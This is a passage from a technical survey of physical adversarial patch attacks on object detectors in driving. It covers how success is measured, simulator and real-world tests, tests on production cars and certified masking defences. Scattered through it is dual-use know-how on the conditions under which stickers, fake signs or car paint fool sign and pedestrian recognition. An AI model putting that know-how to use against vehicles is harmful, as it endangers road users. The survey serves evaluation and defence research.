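| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
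| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All pictures | | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Pasting is least accurate at close range and a steep angle, where it predicts a 59.85% success rate but the real patches almost never worked. *AdvScene* attributes this to the pasted pattern keeping much of its front-facing look, which a real patch loses when seen from the side.

### Errors that cancel in the average

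In the bottom row, which pools the pictures, pasting is off by only 6.5 points, but in one band it is off by nearly 60. Pasting was too low in six of the eight bands and too high in the other two, so pooling cancelled most of the error. The typical error within a band, ignoring its direction, was 19 points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction.

The bottom row also depends on how many pictures the researchers took in each band, and those numbers weren't chosen to match real use. The next table applies two other weightings to the same eight bands. In its last row, the two bands beyond 3 metres each have 40% of the weight, and the other six share the remaining 20% equally.

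| Weighting | Photographed | Pasted | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of pictures | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Equal | 39.3% | 42.1% | 43.2% |
| 80% beyond 3 m | 27.0% | 19.4% | 39.8% |

With equal weights, pasting comes slightly closer than the reconstruction to the real total, although it is much worse in most individual bands. With mostly distant views, the reconstruction is nearly 13 points too high. The real success rate of the same patches ranges from 27% to 45% across the three rows.

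The paper's headline figure, 99.30% consistency with the photographs, has the same problem. It is 100% minus the difference between the two totals in the bottom row of the first table. Every photograph has a matching rendering, but if the patches succeeded equally often in the photographs and the renderings, the consistency would be 100% even if they never succeeded in both images of a pair. Counting the pairs in which both images gave the same result would be a much stricter test.

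Success was unexpectedly higher in the band from 1 to 3 metres and over 45° than from straight ahead. The rates pool seven objects, and different objects may dominate different bands, so the table cannot show how success changes with angle for any single object.

The overestimate at long range matters more. The researchers suggest that errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position have more effect there because the target covers fewer pixels. They draw their later conclusions mainly from shorter distances, but they also apply the method to 28 driving scenes with roadside signs, and a moving car is rarely within 3 metres of a sign. The shapes of the envelopes in those scenes are probably more reliable than the rates.

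An envelope can be lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Moving the camera one way from the anchor view makes the sign harder to read, while moving it the other way may not. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR also had different envelopes for the same kind of attack in the same scenes, so a single view at which both fail doesn't show that they are equally vulnerable at other views.

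In 59 further scenes centred on single objects, success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell quickly away from it. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Optimising over many views (EOT) was the only design technique that clearly widened the range of distances and angles at which patches worked, and nearly all of its benefit came from varying the geometry. Patches designed with only blur and noise, or only lower camera resolution, did little better than patches designed for a single view.

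The researchers also report that the penalty for unprintable colours made little difference. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because they ran their large-scale tests with the patch's original digital colours, without printing it. They also didn't vary weather, shadows or motion blur in their tests.

### What decides success in a simulator

Weather is easier to vary in a simulator. Phute and colleagues built ALLUDE on a commercial game engine and published their results in July 2026. They used 10 objects, each in its own scene, with 9 kinds of weather, 5 camera paths, 4 optimisation methods and 3 detectors, which gives 5,400 combinations. They sampled 100 of these and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86, or 46.5%. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the detection score for the object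 below half of its maximum.

They then fitted a statistical model to the 86 results, removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted.

| Factor | Loss of fit when removed | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Optimisation method | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | Under 1% | 0.75 |

The attack succeeded on the traffic light in all 8 scored combinations and on the fire hydrant in none of 10. Part of this gap may come from how much surface the attacker could change. The program could change only the pedestrian's clothes and the stop sign's face, while it could repaint the whole bus. The attack fooled a fixed raised camera most often (78%) and a camera flying past the object least often (20%). It fooled a fixed camera straight ahead less often (41%) than one circling nearby (65%), so movement alone doesn't explain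 the differences.

Phute and colleagues optimised every attack in the same weather in which they scored it. An attacker could do this only by knowing the weather in advance and changing the pattern to suit it, which is impossible with a painted car. The test therefore shows that an attacker can find a working pattern for most kinds of weather, but not that one pattern works in all of them.

Phute and colleagues also ran a second test with fixed patterns on a car, using the detector DETR. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the detector finds the car accurately in every frame, so a lower score means a stronger attack. CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA are earlier published patterns designed on other detectors. Phute and colleagues designed their own pattern on DETR, for clear noon light and a raised, fixed camera. They used that camera for all the weather rows and clear noon light for the last four rows.

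| Condition | Ordinary paint | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
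| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed camera, straight ahead | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flight past the car | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Close circle | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide circle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

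The random column shows that at night DETR missed a car covered in random noise as often as one with any of the optimised patterns, and at dusk nearly as often. The night and dusk rows therefore can't show whether optimisation helped, only that DETR handles unusual paint badly in poor light. The evidence that optimisation helped comes from noon and from light and medium fog, where DETR found the random car every time but missed the cars with the RAUCA and ALLUDE patterns.

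With a moving camera, the ALLUDE pattern did no better than random noise, and it did slightly worse in the flight past the car and the close circle. RAUCA beat random noise on every camera path, most clearly in the wide circle. A pattern can therefore work in every kind of weather from the view it was designed for and still work in only a small range of conditions overall.

### Why two simulators disagree about weather

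In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that weather made a large difference. They dressed simulated pedestrians in five adversarial textures, each designed using a different detector, and placed them in PADetBench, a simulator-based benchmark by Lian and others. The camera looked down at 60° from 8 to 12 metres away, from eight directions. PADetBench uses separate fixed viewpoints rather than continuous camera paths like ALLUDE's. Each texture stayed the same in all weather. The table shows results averaged over the five textures.

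| Weather | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed with the texture | Attack gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 36.8% | 31.3 |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 70.2% | 39.6 |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 32.5% | 25.6 |
| Fog | 26.4% | 67.5% | 41.1 |
| Fog with rain | 13.9% | 65.2% | 51.3 |

The detector's own failures account for much of the contrast. The raw success rate is 33 points higher on a clear night than on a sunny day, but the gain is only 8 points higher, because the detector already misses many ordinary pedestrians at night. Phute and colleagues excluded combinations in which the detector missed the clean object, which removed some of this effect from their sample. But the gain in the *AdvSerial* test still ranges from 26 to 51 points, so clean misses can't explain all of the contrast.

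The tests also differ in whether the pattern was fixed or optimised for each kind of weather. In the second ALLUDE test, which used fixed patterns, weather moved the scores of CAMOU and FCA from one end of the scale to the other. This supports the idea that optimising for each kind of weather had hidden its effect. However, the RAUCA and ALLUDE patterns were also fixed and worked in all nine kinds of weather, so a strong enough pattern may not need to be redesigned for each one, at least for one car and one camera position.

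The first ALLUDE test, with about ten scored combinations for each kind of weather, was also too small to rule out a large effect. If the true success rate of attacks were 30% in one kind of weather and 60% in another, the standard error of the difference would be about 21 percentage points, so the test would often fail to detect the gap. Its $p$ of 0.84 therefore doesn't mean that weather has no effect.

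The simulators also model rain differently. In ALLUDE, heavier rain comes with denser fog and less light. Huang and colleagues tested rain and foggy rain separately, and the gain was lowest in hard rain and highest in foggy rain. ALLUDE's heavy rain is probably closer to foggy rain, which would explain why rain helps patterns in ALLUDE but not in the *AdvSerial* test.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in fog or darkness came from the optimised patterns. Huang and colleagues give no results for a random texture in this weather test, and the ALLUDE table shows that random noise alone can defeat a detector in the dark. Settling this would require testing ordinary clothes, a random texture and one fixed adversarial texture in the same weather in both simulators, with the same detector and camera positions.

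For now, the safest assumption is that weather matters for many fixed patterns, partly because it weakens the detector and partly because it makes unusual surfaces harder to recognise. The first ALLUDE result is not enough reason to drop weather from the test plan.

The choice of renderer may matter as much as the weather. In another simulation by Huang and colleagues, their attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time at angles up to 60° with the camera 10 metres away. In PADetBench, at 60° and a similar distance, the best of the five textures reached 45.8% on a sunny day. The renderer may not be the only cause of this gap, because the two tests may have used different detectors and success in the first began to drop at around 60°. Still, a simulated success rate alone is a poor guide to the real-world rate.

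### Dividing the work between the four

Each place to test is reliable for some questions and misleading for others.

| Place | Strength | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real captures | Include printing, light and lens | Few conditions, slow to repeat | The reported success rate |
| Pasted patterns | Fast, with real backgrounds | Wrong from the side, and often in light | Discarding weak patterns early |
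| Simulator | Any weather, light or camera path | May not resemble the actual site | Finding out which conditions matter |
| Reconstructed scene | The geometry of the actual site | Fixed light, and errors at long range | Mapping the envelope between real captures |

A tester can start in a simulator, sampling conditions broadly to find the ones that change the result most. Those conditions should get the narrowest bands and the most real captures. Vassilev and colleagues drove a real vehicle to check their simulated results, but with far fewer runs, because physical tests take longer and are harder to arrange.

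The real captures should include at least a few from every band, including the extremes, because a rendering that is accurate at 2 metres may not be at 20. The tester then compares the rendered and real rates in each band, using a tolerance chosen beforehand. Renderings can fill in the views between the photographs in bands where the rates agree, but the tester has to rely on real captures alone in the rest. With a tolerance of 6 points, the data from *AdvScene* would support using renderings of the reconstructed scene in all six bands within 3 metres, but in neither of the two bands beyond. Pasted patterns would meet the tolerance in only one of the eight bands.

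## Counting successes and connecting them to system failure

An attack's success rate depends on which captures count as successes. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts a frame if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or puts the box in the wrong place. Other papers count only misses, or only one particular wrong label. Rates that use different definitions aren't comparable, even with the same detector and sign.

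### Errors that would have happened anyway

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the intended error occurs, including errors that the attack did not cause. In their stop-sign study, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that the attack with the highest ASR averaged 71.2% against the YOLOv2 detector. They also measured how often each detector found a clean sign. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv2 and YOLOv5 missed the sign when each faced an attack designed for it.

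| Distance | YOLOv2, clean | YOLOv2, attacked | YOLOv5, clean | YOLOv5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 11.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 10.6% | 51.6% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% | 47.7% | 96.1% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% | 74.7% | 100% |
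| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 66.4% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 41.0% |

YOLOv2 missed the clean sign so often that the attack gain was only 4.8 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack on YOLOv5 had a much lower ASR but a gain of 14.9 points, about three times as large.

The averages also give the one-metre band from 4 to 5 metres as much weight as each five-metre band. A car at constant speed records about five times as many frames in a five-metre band as in that metre. Weighting the bands by length cuts the gain on YOLOv2 to 1.2 points and leaves the gain on YOLOv5 at about 15.

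Gain can mislead too, because it can't exceed the share of trials in which the system handles the clean object correctly. If fog makes a detector miss 70% of clean signs, even a perfect attack gains only 30 points, the same as a mediocre attack in clear air that raises the miss rate from 0% to 30%. Testers should therefore publish the error rates with and without the attack, as well as the difference.

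### Mean average precision

Papers on detectors often report mean average precision (mAP) instead. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one object class over all thresholds, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

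A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a box has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, its IoU is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. That box is correct with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and wrong with one of 0.75. Two papers that use different thresholds can therefore report very different success rates for an attack that shifts boxes slightly.

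Averaging over classes can hide a serious attack. The public image collection COCO has 80 classes. If stickers cut the average precision for stop signs from 100% to zero and affected nothing else, mAP would fall by only 1.25 points.

Average precision also depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose stickers lower the detector's confidence in every stop sign from 0.9 to 0.25, and no false stop-sign box scores higher than that. Average precision for stop signs stays at 100%, but a car that ignores boxes below 0.3 misses every sign. A test of a deployed system should use that system's own threshold.

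### Why a thousand frames may be one trial

In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a person holding a printed patch. It recorded 30 frames a second, so the car moved about 6.5 cm between frames. Neighbouring frames show the same print in the same light from almost the same place, so if the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

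A standard formula estimates how many independent trials such frames are worth:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of approaches, $k$ the number of frames in each, and $\rho$ the correlation between frames from the same approach. Thirty approaches with 74 frames each yield 2,220 frames. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those frames carry about as much information as 59 independent frames.

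The difference matters most when an attack never works. Suppose it fails in all of 30 independent approaches. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{30}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 9.5%. So the test rules out only rates above about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Treating the 2,220 frames as independent trials, all failures, would put the limit at 0.13%.

To bring the limit down to 1%, a tester needs 299 approaches without a success. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 approaches. Measuring attack gain takes more approaches because both error rates are uncertain. If the rates are about 40% with the attack and 20% without, measuring the gain to within 10 points takes about 150 approaches in each condition. The same numbers apply to sessions at a door with face recognition.

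Separate approaches may not be independent either. Thirty drives past one print on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about other prints or other weather. Testers should spread the drives over several days and alternate clean and attacked signs. When they calculate an uncertainty range from frames, they should resample whole approaches so that frames from one drive stay together.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

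A tracker drops an object only after several misses in a row. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 90% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in ten particular consecutive frames is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector misses either all ten or none, the chance is 0.9. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so testers also need to record how long each run of misses lasts and where it occurs.

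Wang, Luo and colleagues assumed that missed detections were independent in the simulation that found no stop-sign violations. They took the detection rate measured at each distance and removed individual detections at random to match it. This breaks up long runs of misses, so the simulated tracker may have kept signs that a real one would have dropped. They also ran only ten simulations at each speed, and ten failed attacks out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

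Their broader point, that consecutive misses must occur before the car reaches its braking distance, holds up better. They therefore redesigned the attacks to match the sign sizes a camera records on a real approach and to concentrate on the distances at which detection still affects braking. Against YOLOv5, this raised the average ASR from 41.0% to 62.3%, still below the 71.2% of the original attack on YOLOv2. But the simulated car now drove through the stop sign in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all of them at 35 mph.

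At 25 mph, the same pattern caused no violations because the car could brake later, and the detector missed the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres away. At 35 mph, the car had to start braking about 20 metres from the sign, and the detector missed it in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres away. These results assume that the attacker has full access to the detector.

Some older attacks also did better than the ones on stop signs. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern led to a collision with the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. There is no matching figure for ordinary clothes, so it is unknown how much the pattern raised the collision rate. Steering may be more vulnerable to attack than braking. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Sato and others in which patches on the road surface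 made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

### Scores for a whole drive

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that departs from the vehicle's functional or safety requirements. Simulators can count such failures, but many also combine them into one score. *AD²* (2026) uses the scoring rules of the CARLA driving simulator, which multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.8 for running a stop sign or 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

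A car that finishes the route but runs one stop sign scores 80, while one that stops safely halfway and stays there scores 50. The score therefore makes an attack that causes the car to run a stop sign look milder than one that only strands it. If the attacker wants the car to run the sign, testers should report that violation separately.

The kind of failure also affects how far a result generalises. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that attacks making a car stop often work on several driving systems in CARLA, while attacks with other goals need more tailoring to each system.

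*Off the Rails* (2026) counted each type of failure separately for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. Physical patches, tested in simulation, mainly caused frontal collisions and never made the vehicle leave the road or drive the wrong way. For one planner, GTRS-Dense, patches lowered the driving score by at most 3.3%, and the collision rate never exceeded 3.7%. Digital attacks degraded the same planner substantially, so the paper attributes the patches' small effect to the limits of using one patch for many scenes rather than to general robustness.

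### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition and said the attack worked consistently in real driving. Two later papers also tested commercial cars, but each used a single car model and tried each attack only once.

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published hiding attacks and designed each on two substitute networks, giving six designs for each type of sign. They drove past every design three times and counted the attack as successful in a run if the car failed to show the driver the sign when it applied. The cars never failed to show clean signs.

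| Car | Sign | Remembers a detected sign | Designs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both working designs succeeded in all three runs. Two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for networks the attacks weren't designed on. The 6.67% is the success rate for an attacker who picks a design at random. An attacker who could first try all six designs on the same car model would have succeeded every time against C2's stop-sign recognition and never against the other four functions.

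Three runs of each combination give only a rough estimate of its success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that they can't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because its results didn't vary, but exact limits on the success rate can still be calculated. If all three runs fail, the true rate could be as high as 63%, and if all three succeed, it could be as low as 37%. For a function where all 18 runs failed, pooling them lowers the upper limit to about 15% for the average of the six designs.

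They suggest that memory is a major reason the attacks failed, but the table only weakly supports this. C1 has no such memory yet resisted every design, and the only car that an attack fooled does have it. The attacks may have failed simply because the cars' detectors differ from the substitute networks.

The low test speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. A car that needs one second to memorise a sign therefore gets about 22 chances instead of 3. If an attack prevented detection with probability 0.9 in each second, independently, it would succeed in 10% of the slow approaches and 73% of the fast ones.

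### Remembered signs and fake signs

Memory makes hiding a sign harder but makes faking one easier, because the car only has to detect the fake once. Suppose an approach contains $m$ separate chances to memorise a sign, and the attack works at each with probability $f$, independently. Then

$$P_{hide} = f^m, \qquad P_{fake} = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding succeeds in 3% of approaches and faking in 97%. If the five chances were fully correlated, each would succeed in 50%.

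Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas, with a separate $f$ for each distance, to rates they measured on research detectors. One attack from an earlier paper hid a stop sign in 87.1% of frames, but its estimated success per approach was only 45.1%. A fake sign made with a method from the same paper worked in about a third as many frames, yet its estimated success per approach was 87.6%.

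These estimates depend heavily on how quickly a car memorises a sign. Over a 30-metre approach at 25 mph, an attack that hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each chance to memorise it succeeds in 75% of approaches if memorising takes one second, but in only 0.3% if it takes a twentieth of a second. The tests on cars showed only that one second was enough, so Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over that whole range.

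A system's memory of earlier detections could also let a fake sign succeed even if it fools the detector only part of the time. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes printed posters that a detector classifies as a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit sign, although they lack features that people use to recognize those signs, such as the word "STOP".

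In an outdoor test on a research detector, the fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine and 47.8% at night. The researchers argue that the attack could still succeed every time at night against a system that stores the signs it detects. Inferring this from per-frame success rates assumes that the fake sign works for long enough on every approach for the car to store it.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models and measured recognition, not driving. If the stop-sign symbol doesn't appear on the dashboard, the whole recognition system has failed, but the driver can still see the sign and brake.

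### Reading a published claim

These questions apply to any published success rate:

- What is one trial? It may be a frame, an approach or a whole route. *Beyond Crash* (2026), on attacks that steer a car along a path of the attacker's choosing, counts a success only when the victim follows that route. If the paper counts frames, look for the number of separate approaches, prints and days.
- What happened with the clean object and with an unoptimised pattern? In the test with the person in front of the car, the detector found them reliably when they held blank paper. That rules out the paper's size as the cause, but not the effect of holding up something colourful. In the ALLUDE simulations, random noise alone hid a car at night.
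- Which conditions or runs did the researchers leave out? They may have dropped distances at which the clean object was hard to detect, or reported only the best stretch of a recording. Ask for the rate in each band as well, since pooling can cancel large errors, as it did in *AdvScene*.
- What did the attacker know, and when? Check whether they had the model's parameters, knew the view or the weather in advance, or could try several designs on the target and keep the best. A rate for the best of six designs doesn't apply to someone who gets one attempt.
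- What did the whole system do? A missed box, a missing dashboard symbol and a car that fails to stop are different outcomes. If the paper reports only frames, look for the longest run of misses and compare its position with the braking distance at the speed in question.

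## Choosing a defence for the control the attacker has

A defence helps against an attacker only if it limits something the attacker controls or makes it irrelevant. A fence around a camera does not stop an attacker from putting a sticker on a road sign, and software that masks small stickers is no help against a film over the whole lens. Choosing a defence therefore starts with the record of who controls each condition.

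### Masking with a guarantee

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches of any pattern, anywhere in the picture, provided that the patch is small. It covers part of the picture with a blank mask before classifying it. Because the patch's location is unknown, it tries masks in every part of the picture.

If the picture is a strip of ten cells and the patch is at most two cells wide, three masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Mask A covers cells 1 to 4, B covers 4 to 7 and C covers 7 to 10. If the strip shows a stop sign and the attacker puts a patch on cells 8 and 9 to make the classifier output "speed limit", only C hides the patch.

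| First mask | Alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | stop |
| B | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | stop |
| C | stop | stop | stop | stop |

In the first round, the program applies each mask alone. If all the answers matched, it would return that answer. Here the majority answer is "speed limit", but mask C gives a different one, so the program starts a second round, in which it keeps mask C in place and adds every mask in turn. All the answers in C's row are "stop", so the program returns "stop". If they had not all matched, it would have discarded C's answer and moved on to the next mask whose answer differed from the majority. If no such mask had a unanimous row, it would have returned the majority answer.

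The attacker can print anything on cells 8 and 9 without changing C's row or column, because C hides those cells. A wrong label therefore can't be unanimous in the first round or in any row of the second. It can still be the majority in the first round, but then the program finds C's row before it would return the majority label.

This argument depends on the classifier giving the right answer whenever C is in place, whatever the second mask hides. Since the patch could be anywhere, the defender has to check every pair of masks on the clean picture. *Certified accuracy* is the share of labelled test pictures that pass. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack within the stated bounds, including one by someone who knows the defence and the network's parameters. It does not guarantee a correct answer on a new camera picture, because the check needs the true label.

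On a real picture, the masks form a grid. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. For a picture 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and a 6 by 6 grid of masks, $s$ is 33 and $m$ is 64. Each mask then hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. The check covers 666 combinations: 630 pairs and 36 single masks.

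### Where the guarantee stops

With that grid, the best version of PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and had a certified accuracy of 62.1%. The same network scored 84.8% on clean pictures without the defence, so adding it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Certified accuracy depends heavily on the bounds set on the patch. It fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch of 2% but 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, because the defender then has to check combinations of four masks. Certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle covering 1% of the picture instead of a square.

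An attacker with stickers can easily exceed such bounds. The earlier stop-sign threat model allowed any number of stickers covering up to a fifth of the sign's face, or about 17% of an image that the sign just fills. If the classifier sees the whole scene, even a poster that starts within the bounds can exceed them as the camera approaches. If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, there may be no mask that covers it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

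Projected light usually breaks the assumption that everything outside the patch stays the same, because even a projector showing black adds some light to the whole area it covers. A film on the lens can also break it by blurring every pixel. A mask large enough to remove such a change would hide the whole picture. The guarantee could still hold for a tiny mark on the lens that affects only a few pixels. But it could fail for an ordinary sticker bright enough to change the camera's automatic exposure, because this alters the pixels around the sticker.

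### Recent certified results

Road signs are harder than ImageNet because a single mask can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German road-sign pictures with normally trained networks. For one network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border and 50–59% with a mask over the centre. They then trained the networks on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5–60.0%.

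The better of the new networks, defended with PatchCleanser, reached 85.7% accuracy against actual patches pasted in digitally. But these patches targeted the undefended network, so the accuracy against the strongest possible patch of that size is between the certified 60.0% and 85.7%.

A system in use also needs a way to check which of its current answers can be trusted. Without a true label, it could check whether the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks as it does for the unmasked picture. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this check can never certify a picture that already contains a working patch, if the clean version would have passed. The classifier gives the attacker's answer for the unmasked picture but a different one when a mask hides the patch. MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to get round this. On ImageNet pictures where a 32-pixel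 patch had fooled the undefended classifier, it gave a certified correct answer 24.8% of the time, compared with 0% for PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims the highest ImageNet figure, with only one round of masking. Its masks cover every possible patch position $k$ times. If the answers for the masked pictures disagree, the program returns the label that appears exactly $k$ times. The theorems in the main text establish how many masks this coverage needs, but they don't prove that the vote is safe. With $k = 6$, an attacker could try to make the classifier give the same wrong label to six of the pictures in which the patch is still visible, which would tie with the right label. Until someone rules this out, the figure is not an established guarantee.

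| Defence | Pictures | Patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask (claimed) | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | Road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

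A defender who only needs an alarm can certify more pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% for this easier task with a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 64.9% for earlier masking methods on the same network. But an attacker who wants to stop the system from working can then set off the alarm.

### Training on attacks and removing patches

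*Adversarial training* adds attacked pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its usual form, it looks for network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(A(x,p)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into picture $x$, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from the right label $y$. The inner search looks for the worst patch, and the outer one adjusts the network to withstand it. In practice, the inner search covers only the objects and kinds of pattern that the developer thought of.

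Patch removal cleans the network's input without changing the network. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) flattens areas where brightness changes sharply. Jedi searches for areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a second network to find the patch and fill in its outline. All three depend on an adversarial patch looking different from an ordinary surface.

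Wu and colleagues compared these methods with AdROD, their own defence. They took patches designed to fool the undefended detector and pasted them onto stored pictures. The first five numeric columns give the share of frames in which the attack succeeded. The last two give mAP on clean pictures and running time as a multiple of the undefended detector's.

| Defence | Stop sign | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person | Traffic light | Car | Clean mAP | Time |
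|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 37.5% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 91.3% | 56.2% | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 75.1% | 36.0% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 89.5% | 53.7% | 6.7 |
| LGS | 52.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% | 35.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 1.1 |
| SAC | 72.8% | 37.5% | 63.5% | 13.1% | 64.4% | 55.8% | 5.6 |
| Jedi | 65.5% | 48.3% | 58.7% | 54.7% | 88.2% | – | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 51.2% | 91.3% | 55.7% | 96.6 |
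| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 9.3% | 67.6% | 48.3% | 61.4% | 53.9% | 1 |
| AdROD | 19.5% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 54.1% | 13.1 |

Adversarial training on stop signs worked well for stop signs but barely helped for people with patches. An attacker who knows what the training covered can choose another object or kind of pattern. They can also design a new patch against the retrained network. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, so the 19.0% may be too low for an informed attacker.

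Against the smooth patch, the detector did worse with LGS or Jedi than with no defence. But a smooth patch is also a weaker attack. Against LGS, the ordinary patch still succeeded more often, at 52.1% compared with 41.4% for the smooth patch. An attacker should therefore test both patches against the defence instead of assuming that the one that avoids detection is better.

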